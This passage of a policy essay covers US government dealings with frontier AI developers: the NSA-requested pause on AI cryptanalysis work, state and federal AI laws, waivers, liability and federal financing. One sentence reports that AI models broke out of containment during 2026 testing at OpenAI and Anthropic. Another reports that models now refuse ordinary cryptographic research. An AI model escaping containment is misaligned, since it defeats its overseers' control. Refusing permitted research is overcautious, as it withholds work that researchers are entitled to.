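Cryptography is a harder case, because its researchers are spread widely and the "born secret" rule does not apply. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were improving unexpectedly fast at mathematics that might help break encryption. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause that work, partly because it feared China might steal it, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

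Unnamed sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, said that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October and that Google had nearly stopped by November. They also said the NSA was considering clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, limits on what customers could ask models to do, and a first look at important findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

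On 2 December the government urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses did not affect the official post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat.

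The companies defended searching for weaknesses before a model's release and did not announce a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Sam Altman sounded more willing to defer. He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

The NSA did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). It said on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was protecting the companies from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). The agency's power to impose restrictions is unclear (Democracy Now!, *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech*, 2026). The companies appear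 to have done this research themselves, and nobody has reported a patent application, so the ordinary classification rules and the invention secrecy law do not obviously apply. The agency seems to have relied on the companies' consent, though a company that sells to the Pentagon and wants clearances has good reasons to consent.

The argument for withholding the methods is sound. An attacker could use them within days, but banks and hospitals may take years to replace their encryption. Secrecy helps if defenders can finish before someone else finds the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI are working unusually fast and expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. One of Reuters' sources noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, a Chinese laboratory could find the same weaknesses before even these two companies are safe.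 The government was therefore wise to warn people that the weaknesses existed while keeping the methods secret.

The argument for stopping the search is weaker. A company that stops searching cannot tell defenders which systems to replace first. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on research would leave the public and the government more exposed. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". One source said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. Foreign cryptographers might also lose access to their own results if American officials classified them.

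Restrictions on customers can reach further than restrictions on staff. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, reports in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026) that Anthropic now forbids its customers to use Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The company expects the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but those sessions could involve a large part of the world's academic cryptographers. Anthropic concedes that the ban may block legitimate work on new encryption and number theory. Grubbs says that models have begun to refuse to help with ordinary research that they would have helped with weeks earlier.

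### Who gains from shared secrets

A developer needs some secret information to make its model safe, as supporters of sharing argue. Government testers also learn more when the developer's engineers can see why a test failed. These benefits come mostly from warnings and tests, which require the government to share very little secret information.

Training on secret data would increase the advantage of companies that already work closely with the Pentagon, because a competitor could not read the requirements without a clearance. Grubbs expects the same pattern in cryptography, with companies such as Google and Oracle negotiating exceptions that start-ups and independent researchers will not get.

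Secrecy also lets mistakes continue, as it did when other agencies kept buying Dennis Montgomery's software after the CIA had stopped trusting it. The executive order forbids officials to classify information to hide an error or restrain competition. But only people with authorised access to the information can use the order's procedure for challenging a classification. A competitor that suspects favouritism would have to file a Freedom of Information Act request, which the agency could refuse because the records are classified.

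The government can reduce both problems by letting at least two companies train models on the same data in the same building. Cleared officials could then compare the models' answers. If one model failed, its owner would find it much harder to blame the data.

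## Which laws the executive can waive, and which only a legislature can

A developer with a clearance and a government contract must still obey the laws that bind other companies. Congress has written waiver clauses into some of those laws, and a president or an agency head can use them quickly, but most are narrow and temporary. OpenAI's first request in its 2025 proposal was for relief from state AI laws and from liability. Congress has not passed a clause that lets an official grant that relief.

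### Waivers that already exist

| What the developer wants | The test in the law or rule | How long relief lasts |
|---|---|---|
| To start work before an environmental review | The Interior Department's rule requires an emergency that makes it "necessary to take urgently needed actions" first | Only for the urgent actions |
| A site on a military base | A long lease must "promote the national defense or be in the public interest" | Five years, or longer if the Pentagon makes that finding |
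| Exemption from limits on toxic air pollution | The technology to comply "is not available", and an exemption serves "national security interests" | Up to two years, renewable |
| Relief from record-keeping duties in securities law | An agency head's "specific, written directive", under presidential authority | One year, renewable |
| Use of copyrighted work for the government | "Authorization or consent of the Government" | As long as the government work continues |

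The National Environmental Policy Act makes federal agencies study "major Federal actions" before they take them. It has no general national security waiver, although Lehane suggested using one. Many data centres need no review under this law, because private companies are building them on private land with their own money. If a project needs a federal permit or federal land, the agency normally has one year for a short review and two for a full one. In April 2025 the Interior Department used Trump's energy emergency declaration to cut these times to about 14 and 28 days for energy projects. A declared emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

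That July, Trump told agencies to define types of large data-centre project that need no detailed review. He also told them to presume that federal money covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger one. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee, for AI data centres. The Environmental Protection Agency set up a working group to advise companies on data-centre permits, according to Dentons' *Executive Order Establishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Any company with a large enough project can get this help without special status.

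No president had used the Clean Air Act's national-security exemption before 2025. Trump applied it to coal-fired power stations that April, and by the end of the year he had extended it to chemical plants, medical sterilisers, iron-ore processors, a copper smelter and coke ovens. Each time he declared that the technology to comply was unavailable, though the EPA had found in 2024 that most coal capacity already met the main limit he was waiving. Environmental groups sued. For an AI developer, the exemption could cover the gas turbines and diesel generators at a data centre. The company would still need a separate permit before building a large source of pollution, and that permit is more likely to delay the project.

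The securities clause covers only the duties of publicly traded companies to keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls. If an agency head orders a company in writing to do something for national security that conflicts with those duties, the company is not liable for obeying. It could therefore disguise payments for a secret project in its accounts, but the laws against fraud would still prohibit it from lying to investors about its profits. The agency must keep a file of its directives and send Congress's intelligence committees a summary each year.

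An administration can also promise not to enforce a law. Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app by January 2025 or lose access to the American market, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for about a year while he arranged a sale. Apple and Google carried TikTok in their app stores, relying on letters from the attorney general. A developer has reason to be wary of such a promise, because the next administration could bring a case over the same conduct and the promise doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs.

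Congress can write a much broader waiver. In 2005 it let the secretary of homeland security waive "all legal requirements" that the secretary thought would slow the building of border barriers. It has not passed a similar waiver for AI.

### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers a company of OpenAI's size whether or not anyone calls its system AGI.

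Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties for developers. A developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model before making it available to others. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services its assessments of catastrophic risk and tell the office about critical safety incidents. It normally has 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

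New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, from 2028, will also require an annual independent audit, which neither of the other laws requires.

A facility clearance, a Pentagon contract or an NSA designation would not exempt a developer from state law. CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software company Black Duck as saying that the June 2026 order on covered frontier models "does not displace the state-by-state rules".

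California makes some allowances for federal work. A developer can redact what it publishes to protect national security, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The state may also accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if it is at least as strict. In his signing message, quoted by Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025), Governor Newsom said that if national standards "maintain or exceed" the bill's protections, further action would be needed to align the bill with them. A Pentagon contract could therefore stop a developer from publishing details of a secret model, but it would not excuse the company from reporting on the models it sells to other customers.

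### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

Trump tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge such laws in court. He gave the commerce secretary 90 days to list the most onerous ones. States with laws on the list would become ineligible for part of their remaining federal broadband money, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

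The order also directed two agencies to examine existing federal powers that might override state law. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices displaces state rules that require models to alter truthful answers.

None of this repeals a state law, because a president can override one only with authority from Congress or the Constitution. Mark and Scher conclude that agencies would need new legislation to license AI models, partly because courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. The Federal Communications Commission would face the same objection if it tried to pre-empt California's SB 53. The argument that California is regulating other states' commerce has also been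 weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld the state's rules for pork sold there, even though most of the affected farmers were elsewhere.

Two of the largest states enacted AI laws despite the threat of losing money. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 the following July.

### What Congress has considered

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development or penalising a developer because someone else broke the law with its model. The order had no power to do this. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children, decide where data centres go, and set rules for their own use of AI. The framework opposed any new federal body to regulate AI, so it would have removed SB 53 without requiring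 anything comparable in its place. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned at the time that a lack of consensus could doom the effort.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, followed with a draft of the Great American AI Act. Its central provision would have federal rules override state ones for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override too many state laws.

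Obernolte and Trahan answered this criticism in July with the FRONTIER Act, which would displace fewer state laws and impose more requirements. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill would pre-empt only state rules on the transparency, auditing and incident reporting of catastrophic risks, and its targets are the California, New York and Illinois laws. General laws and state rules on how people use AI would remain in force.

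The developer would exchange three state regimes for a demanding federal one. Its duties would depend on its size.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pass through an independent audit each year |
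| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would forbid a developer to tie an auditor's pay to the audit's result. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, and both the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could sue. The commerce secretary could temporarily restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

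Senators were working on a tougher bill. Their September draft combined pre-emption with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, as described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

No pre-emption bill has become law, and pending bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that after November's elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes, and then Trump's signature. Jung (2026) argued in June, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient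 for AI Preemption*, that pre-emption would require bipartisan compromise, and the election has made that more obviously true. Democrats also gained six governorships, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz proposed a general way to waive federal rules in September 2025. Under the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to suspend particular rules to let it test or sell an AI product. The office would have 14 days to send the request to the agency in charge of each rule, and the agency would normally have 90 days to decide. If the agency missed the deadline, the office could presume it had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the office, which could approve the waiver within 60 days.

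A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The office would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had changed or the company had broken its agreement. The company would have to report any harm within 72 hours, and consumers could still sue for damages.

The bill covers only rules made by federal agencies. It would not suspend an act of Congress or a state law, so the developer would still be subject to copyright law and SB 53. Any company with an AI product could apply, and claiming to have built AGI would give it no advantage.

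The SANDBOX Act's safety test would require the agency to weigh risks to health, physical damage to consumers' property, and unfair trade practices. The theft of a model's weights fits none of these unless someone can show that it is likely to injure people, a gap that matters more for a leading developer than for a small one. Cruz says companies would operate within "guardrails for safety and accountability", according to IAPP. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation", and the consumer group NCLC joined a letter against waivers that could last a decade. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Bill Overview*. Unless it passes within weeks, Cruz would have to reintroduce it in a Senate that Democrats control.

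### Copyright and lawsuits

A president cannot excuse a developer from copyright law for its commercial products. The White House said in March that it believes training on copyrighted material is lawful, but it wanted the courts to decide and asked Congress not to interfere. Copyright claims can be expensive for developers. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

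Government work is an exception. If a contractor infringes a copyright while acting for the government and with its consent, the owner can sue only the United States, in the Court of Federal Claims, for compensation. The Pentagon could therefore let a developer train a military model on copyrighted manuals, and the government would owe the publishers compensation. The developer could not use the same permission to train a model for paying customers.

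A general shield against lawsuits would also require an act of Congress, because state law governs most claims for injury. Congress gave gun makers such protection in 2005, with some exceptions, but shows little sign of doing the same for AI. Even Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft "Trump America AI Act", from March, differed from the White House on developers' liability and on copyright, according to Alston & Bird. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

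### The government contractor defence

Courts have created a narrower protection from liability for companies that build what the government orders. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward against the water, and a jury awarded the father $725,000. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a contractor is not liable for such a design if the government approved "reasonably precise specifications", the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about.

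The court reasoned that officials who design military equipment must weigh safety against performance, and that state juries should not overrule them. Contractors would otherwise add the cost of lawsuits to their prices.

An AI developer would struggle to use the government contractor defence for a standard product. In Boyle v. United Technologies, Justice Antonin Scalia gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. The defence would not cover the design of the escape hatch, because the government made no decision about it. Much the same applies when an agency buys access to GPT-6 Astra. The developer of a custom military model would have a stronger case, but a contract that asks for 95% accuracy on satellite images does not specify how the model should behave when it is wrong. That behaviour comes from training, and no official approves it in detail. For the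 defence to apply, the government would probably have to set specific limits and tests for the behaviour that caused the harm.

The duty to warn gives the developer a reason to be candid. A company that hid a failed safety test from the Pentagon would lose the defence if that failure later injured someone.

The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Department of Homeland Security strengthen this protection for anti-terrorism technology. The department can limit a company's liability to the insurance it carries, and can certify a product so that courts presume the contractor defence applies. Its designations last five to eight years. An AI system that screens cargo might qualify, but the protection covers only claims arising from an act of terrorism. For other extraordinary risks, the developer would have to ask for indemnification.

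### Antitrust protection for approved agreements

Competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk prosecution as a cartel. The AI companies that want to pace their research together would face that risk even if they signed an accord at the White House, because an agreement to delay new models could look like an agreement to restrict supply.

The DPA offers a way to do so. The president must find conditions that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" before officials can invite companies to write a voluntary agreement. The attorney general, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, must conclude that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. A government official chairs the meetings, and antitrust officials can monitor them. The agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it.

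A company later sued under antitrust law can use the agreement as a defence, but only for actions the agreement covers. It loses the defence if it acted in order to violate antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries of masks and other equipment during the pandemic.

An approved agreement could let AI developers warn one another about attempted thefts or agree on a waiting period after training. It could also let the largest companies set terms that smaller ones cannot meet. The review by antitrust officials is meant to prevent this, but Andrew Ferguson would take part as chairman of the commission while also helping to lead the president's AI task force. Publishing the agreement and admitting any developer that met its terms would be better protection.

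### Europe's exclusion for military systems

The European Union wrote an exemption into its AI Act from the start. The Act does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". No official has to grant the exemption, and it does not expire. It applies whether the operator is an army or a private contractor.

Most general-purpose products do not qualify for the exemption because of the word "exclusively". Suppose an American developer sells one model to a European defence ministry for planning operations and to hospitals for writing letters. The ministry's system can fall outside the act, but the hospitals' version cannot. As the provider of a general-purpose model, the developer must still document the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is among the most powerful, the act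 also requires the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. If the ministry later used its version for civilian work, that version would come under the act too.

A developer could avoid this only by building a separate military product and following the rules in the rest of its business. California's law treats secret federal work in roughly this way. The boundary is sensible because the reason for secrecy disappears once a company sells the model to the public.

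### Speed, fifty rules and an untested system

Supporters of exemptions are right that some procedures are slower than the technology. By Lehane's figures, FedRAMP approval for cloud services takes longer than the time between releases of many leading models. The executive can fix such delays itself, and the agency that runs FedRAMP began prioritising AI services in August 2025. Environmental waivers are less helpful than supporters suggest, because a data centre can have every federal approval and still wait years for a grid connection.

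The case for one national rule depends on which state laws its supporters mean. Representative Scott Peters supports the FRONTIER Act because it would set uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", as quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Lehane's count of state bills overstates the patchwork, because most bills fail and only three states have enacted the frontier safety laws that the FRONTIER Act names. An August 2026 commentary in Fortune argues that fear of a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality", because the states that have acted are in effect setting a national standard.

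The three laws support that view so far. A developer that wrote one framework, reported every serious incident within 72 hours and hired one auditor would meet most of the duties in all three states. SB 53 has been in force throughout 2026, and it did not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from releasing their strongest models to date. States differ more in their laws on how businesses use AI, such as rules against discrimination in hiring, so the argument for uniformity is stronger there. The argument would also become stronger if California adopted the shutdown power and limits on self-improvement that a state report recommended in November.

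Some evidence suggests that temporary waivers help companies. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that financial start-ups raised about 15% more capital after they entered Britain's regulatory sandbox. The amount raised is a measure of investors' confidence rather than safety. The British regulator was also supervising small trials, and it could foresee the worst outcomes and compensate for them.

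Exempting a developer that claims AGI is different because, if its system really can do most intellectual work, regulators have less experience of how it might fail, and the harm could reach people who never used it. The breakouts at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 happened while the companies were testing their models, so a trial does not guarantee that a system will be contained. If the system is unprecedented, as the developer argues, that is a reason to change rules that don't fit it, but a poor reason to suspend the duties to test it and report incidents.

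The FRONTIER Act handles one such conflict well. A developer that supplies a model for secret national-security work could delay publishing its safety report until it deployed the model more widely, but would still have to send the report to the Commerce Department by the day the secret work began.

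## What federal money buys, and who bears the losses

A developer that gets every exemption it wants still has to pay for its data centres. The government can help by buying the company's products, cutting its taxes, lending to it, taking shares in it or covering its liability to other people. Some of these methods cost taxpayers a known sum, while others cost nothing at first but a great deal if the company fails.

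### Seven kinds of support

| Instrument | What the developer gets | What the public gets | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | Revenue | A product or service | Federal Acquisition Regulation, or the Pentagon's power to sign "other transactions" |
| Advance purchase commitment | A certain customer for something it has not yet made | A claim on the output, often at a fixed price | DPA Title III, section 303 |
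| Tax credit | A lower tax bill | More investment of a kind that Congress wants | Tax code, such as section 48D for chip factories |
| Loan | Cash, usually at a low interest rate | Repayment with interest | DPA section 302; Energy Department and Pentagon lending programmes |
| Loan guarantee | Cheaper loans from private lenders | Any fees it charges | DPA section 301; the same lending programmes |
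| Share stake | Cash, or goodwill if it donates the shares | Part of any rise in the company's value | No general law; past deals used the CHIPS Act and DPA Title III |
| Indemnification | Protection from claims larger than its insurance | Dangerous work that no company would otherwise accept | Public Law 85-804 |

The public risks little in an ordinary purchase, because an agency that dislikes the product can stop buying it. An advance commitment is riskier, but it can persuade a bank to finance a factory that has no customers yet. In 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, at least $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years. If the market price falls to $70, the government pays the other $40 a kilogram.

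Before using Title III of the Defense Production Act to commit to a purchase, the president must find that the item is essential to national defence and that American industry cannot be expected to supply it in time without help. President Biden made this finding for electrical transformers in 2022. The same finding would be hard to make for AI models while several companies compete to sell them. Title III also expires unless Congress renews it, and its fund can normally carry only $750 million from one year to the next.

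Any company that builds an eligible chip factory can claim a tax credit worth 35% of its investment, and no official chooses who receives it. The company keeps the money even if the factory never makes a profit. The credit, as Congress wrote it, covers only projects that start construction by the end of 2026.

Federal loans already support AI indirectly. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity. The power company owes the money, so an AI developer's bankruptcy alone would not cause the public to lose it.

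The DPA's rules would make it hard to guarantee a leading developer's loans. Officials must find that the borrower cannot get credit on reasonable terms without a guarantee, which is difficult to show for a company as valuable as OpenAI. They also cannot use a guarantee mainly to prevent a bankruptcy, unless the president certifies that the company's failure would seriously harm defence production. Congress tightened these rules in 1970, after the Pentagon planned to guarantee $200 million in loans for the failing Penn Central railway.

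### What a guarantee would cost

As an illustration, suppose the government guarantees $50 billion of a developer's loans. Suppose also that the developer has a 20% chance of defaulting, and that the government would recover 40% of the money after a default by selling the buildings and chips. A default would cost taxpayers $30 billion, so the expected cost of the guarantee is 20% of that, or $6 billion.

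The developer gains as soon as it borrows. If the guarantee lowers its interest rate by three percentage points, it saves $1.5 billion a year.

In return, the government might charge an upfront fee of 2% of the loan ($1 billion). It might also take warrants, which are rights to buy the company's shares later at a price fixed today. In the table, the warrants are worth $5 billion if the developer repays its loans and nothing if it defaults.

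| Terms of the guarantee | Result if the developer repays | Result if it defaults | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee or warrants | $0 | −$30 billion | −$6 billion |
| 2% fee | +$1 billion | −$29 billion | −$5 billion |
| Warrants | +$5 billion | −$30 billion | −$2 billion |
| Both | +$6 billion | −$29 billion | −$1 billion |

Warrants improve taxpayers' average outcome the most, but they don't protect taxpayers in a default, because the shares become worthless just when the government has to pay on the guarantee. A fee alone would have to reach 12% to cover the expected cost, and a developer that could afford that might not need the guarantee.

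The estimate is also sensitive to demand for AI. If demand collapsed, defaults would rise, and recoveries would fall because many data centres would come up for sale at once. With a 40% chance of default and only 20% recovered, the expected cost is $16 billion.

Until the 1990s the federal budget generally recorded a guarantee as free until the borrower defaulted, which made guarantees look cheaper than grants. The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 requires an agency to estimate the lifetime cost of a guarantee in today's money and to have that amount from Congress before it signs. In the example it would need $6 billion, less any fees. The White House therefore could not grant such a guarantee by itself unless Congress had already provided the money or the borrower paid the whole cost. If the estimate proves too low, the Treasury pays the difference without another vote, so an agency that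 wants a deal has a reason to be optimistic about the risk.

### OpenAI and the "backstop"

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, publicly raised the idea of a federal guarantee in early November 2025. The company's planned computing infrastructure was to cost more than $1 trillion, and nobody knew how long an AI data centre would stay useful. Friar said a guarantee would "really drop the cost of the financing", according to SpaceDaily's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). The uncertainty about useful life was her reason for wanting a guarantee, but it was also a reason for the government to be careful, because chips that soon become obsolete are poor collateral.

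Critics attacked the remark at once (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). Friar then wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". Her point, she wrote, was that industry and government should each play their part in building industrial capacity. The next morning David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout because, he said, the country had "at least 5 major frontier model companies" (quoted by The Blaze). A day later, other officials said there were no plans even to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

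Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres and that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions, according to Tom's Hardware (2025). He made an exception for chip factories in the United States, saying the company had discussed loan guarantees for them. Lehane's proposal to the White House that March had backed guarantees more broadly.

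OpenAI did not withdraw its request, made in a letter to the White House dated 27 October, to extend the 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and electrical equipment. On $50 billion of eligible spending, that credit would cost the government $17.5 billion for certain, nearly three times the expected cost of the guarantee in the example. The guarantee, which drew the public anger, might well have been the cheaper form of help. Unlike a guarantee, though, a tax credit is open to every company that qualifies, and its cost cannot suddenly jump in a crisis.

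Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and another White House official on 18 November asking about any plans to support AI companies. Her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), cited OpenAI's public campaign for tax incentives and guarantees. In a second letter in January, she called such incentives and guarantees "important tools" for critical industries but accused OpenAI of "privatizing profits" while the public covered its possible losses, according to Senator Warren's office (2026).

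Sacks's argument is good if one company fails because of its own mistakes. It is weaker if AI companies all borrow against similar chips, expecting similar profits, since a slump could then ruin several of them in the same year. The government would face the most pressure to rescue the industry in that case.

### The 5% offer

Altman had also been discussing giving the government shares in OpenAI. He first proposed this to Trump in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In April 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would pay returns directly to citizens. Semafor reports that Altman imagined a mixture of Alaska's oil fund and Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

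On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Other leading American developers would contribute the same share to a common fund, though none had agreed to do so. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, its stake would have been worth about $43 billion, or some $320 for each American household. According to Tom's Hardware, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would require large AI companies to hand over 50% of their voting shares to a fund that his office valued at $7 trillion, and would pay every American $1,000 a year.

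The fund might have little to pay out at first because AI companies reinvest their money. An analyst quoted in Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* said not to expect normal dividends "for a very long time". Until then, the fund could pay households only by selling shares.

Critics focused on the conflict of interest. The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies* describes a government that owns part of a company it regulates as "both shareholder and referee". The release of GPT-5.6 illustrates the concern. In late June OpenAI delayed the model's wide release at the administration's request. Altman had discussed the stake with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Reuters story carried by CTV News, and the same two men took part in the talks about the release. Fortune (2026) reports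 that OpenAI received approval and released the model to the public on 9 July. There is no evidence that the offer influenced the decision, and the idea was more than a year older than the delay, but officials involved in both discussions cannot easily show that it had no influence.

The government would have little financial reason to avoid a safety delay. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 2%, a 5% stake would lose about $850 million, a tiny amount compared with federal revenue of more than $5 trillion a year. Political pressure against a delay could be much stronger if more than 100 million households could watch the value of their AI shares on a phone. Any official who delayed a model would then have to explain why those households' balances had fallen.

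The R Street Institute warns in its *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* that politicians could use ownership to influence the answers AI models give, and that unprofitable companies partly owned by the government might later expect a bailout. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters that a stake might reassure investors about American regulation but that other countries could demand shares in return for access to their markets. Investors who spoke to Axios for *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) thought the offer seemed like a publicity stunt.

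The plan also raised unanswered legal questions, including how the shares would reach the Treasury, what votes they would carry and who would run the fund (The Next Web, 2026). According to Forkast, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the company and could appoint and remove its directors, while Microsoft owned about 27%. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to 5% of the enlarged company, the foundation's holding would fall to 24.7%. Axios and The Decoder reported that the plan might need an act of Congress.

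The federal government had not taken a stake by the autumn. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, expected some of the largest public pension plans to profit from the AI boom long before any proposal for a public stake succeeded. Savers in those plans could share in the companies' gains without the federal government becoming a shareholder. A tax on profits would also give the public a share, including people who have no pension.

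### Lockheed, Chrysler and Solyndra

In 1971 Lockheed, a large defence contractor, was close to bankruptcy. It had lost money on military work, and the British company that made engines for its new TriStar airliner had collapsed. Congress voted to guarantee up to $250 million in bank loans to Lockheed, by a margin of one vote in the Senate and three in the House. Lockheed repaid the loans by 1977, and the government earned about $31 million in fees. But Lockheed lost roughly $2.5 billion on the TriStar before it stopped making the airliner in the 1980s. The guarantee preserved a defence supplier at no direct cost to taxpayers, but it also let Lockheed keep spending on an airliner that too few airlines wanted.

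Chrysler, then the third-largest American carmaker, asked for help in 1979. Congress authorized up to $1.5 billion in loan guarantees, on condition that workers, banks, suppliers and others provided about $2 billion in concessions and new finance. The government also took warrants to buy 14.4 million Chrysler shares. Chrysler borrowed $1.2 billion and repaid it in 1983, seven years early. It then asked the government to give up the warrants, but the government refused and auctioned them, and Chrysler bought them for $311 million. In 2009 the company went bankrupt, and the Treasury lost about $1.3 billion on a second rescue.

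Solyndra made tube-shaped solar panels that used no silicon. Silicon was expensive when the Energy Department began considering the company's application, but the price of silicon soon fell sharply, and ordinary panels became much cheaper. The department guaranteed a $535 million federal loan in September 2009. White House staff had pressed budget officials to finish their review in time for the vice president to appear at the factory's ground-breaking. When Solyndra ran short of cash in early 2011, private investors lent it another $75 million, and the department agreed to let them recover that money before taxpayers were repaid. The company went bankrupt that year, and the government lost nearly all of the $528 million that Solyndra had drawn. The department's inspector general later found that the company had given officials inaccurate and misleading information.

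Like Solyndra, a developer that announces AGI may have excellent technology and still default on its federal loan, because a competitor can offer something almost as good for much less. Chinese open-weight models already put that kind of pressure on American prices.

### Intel's shares and the vaccine contracts

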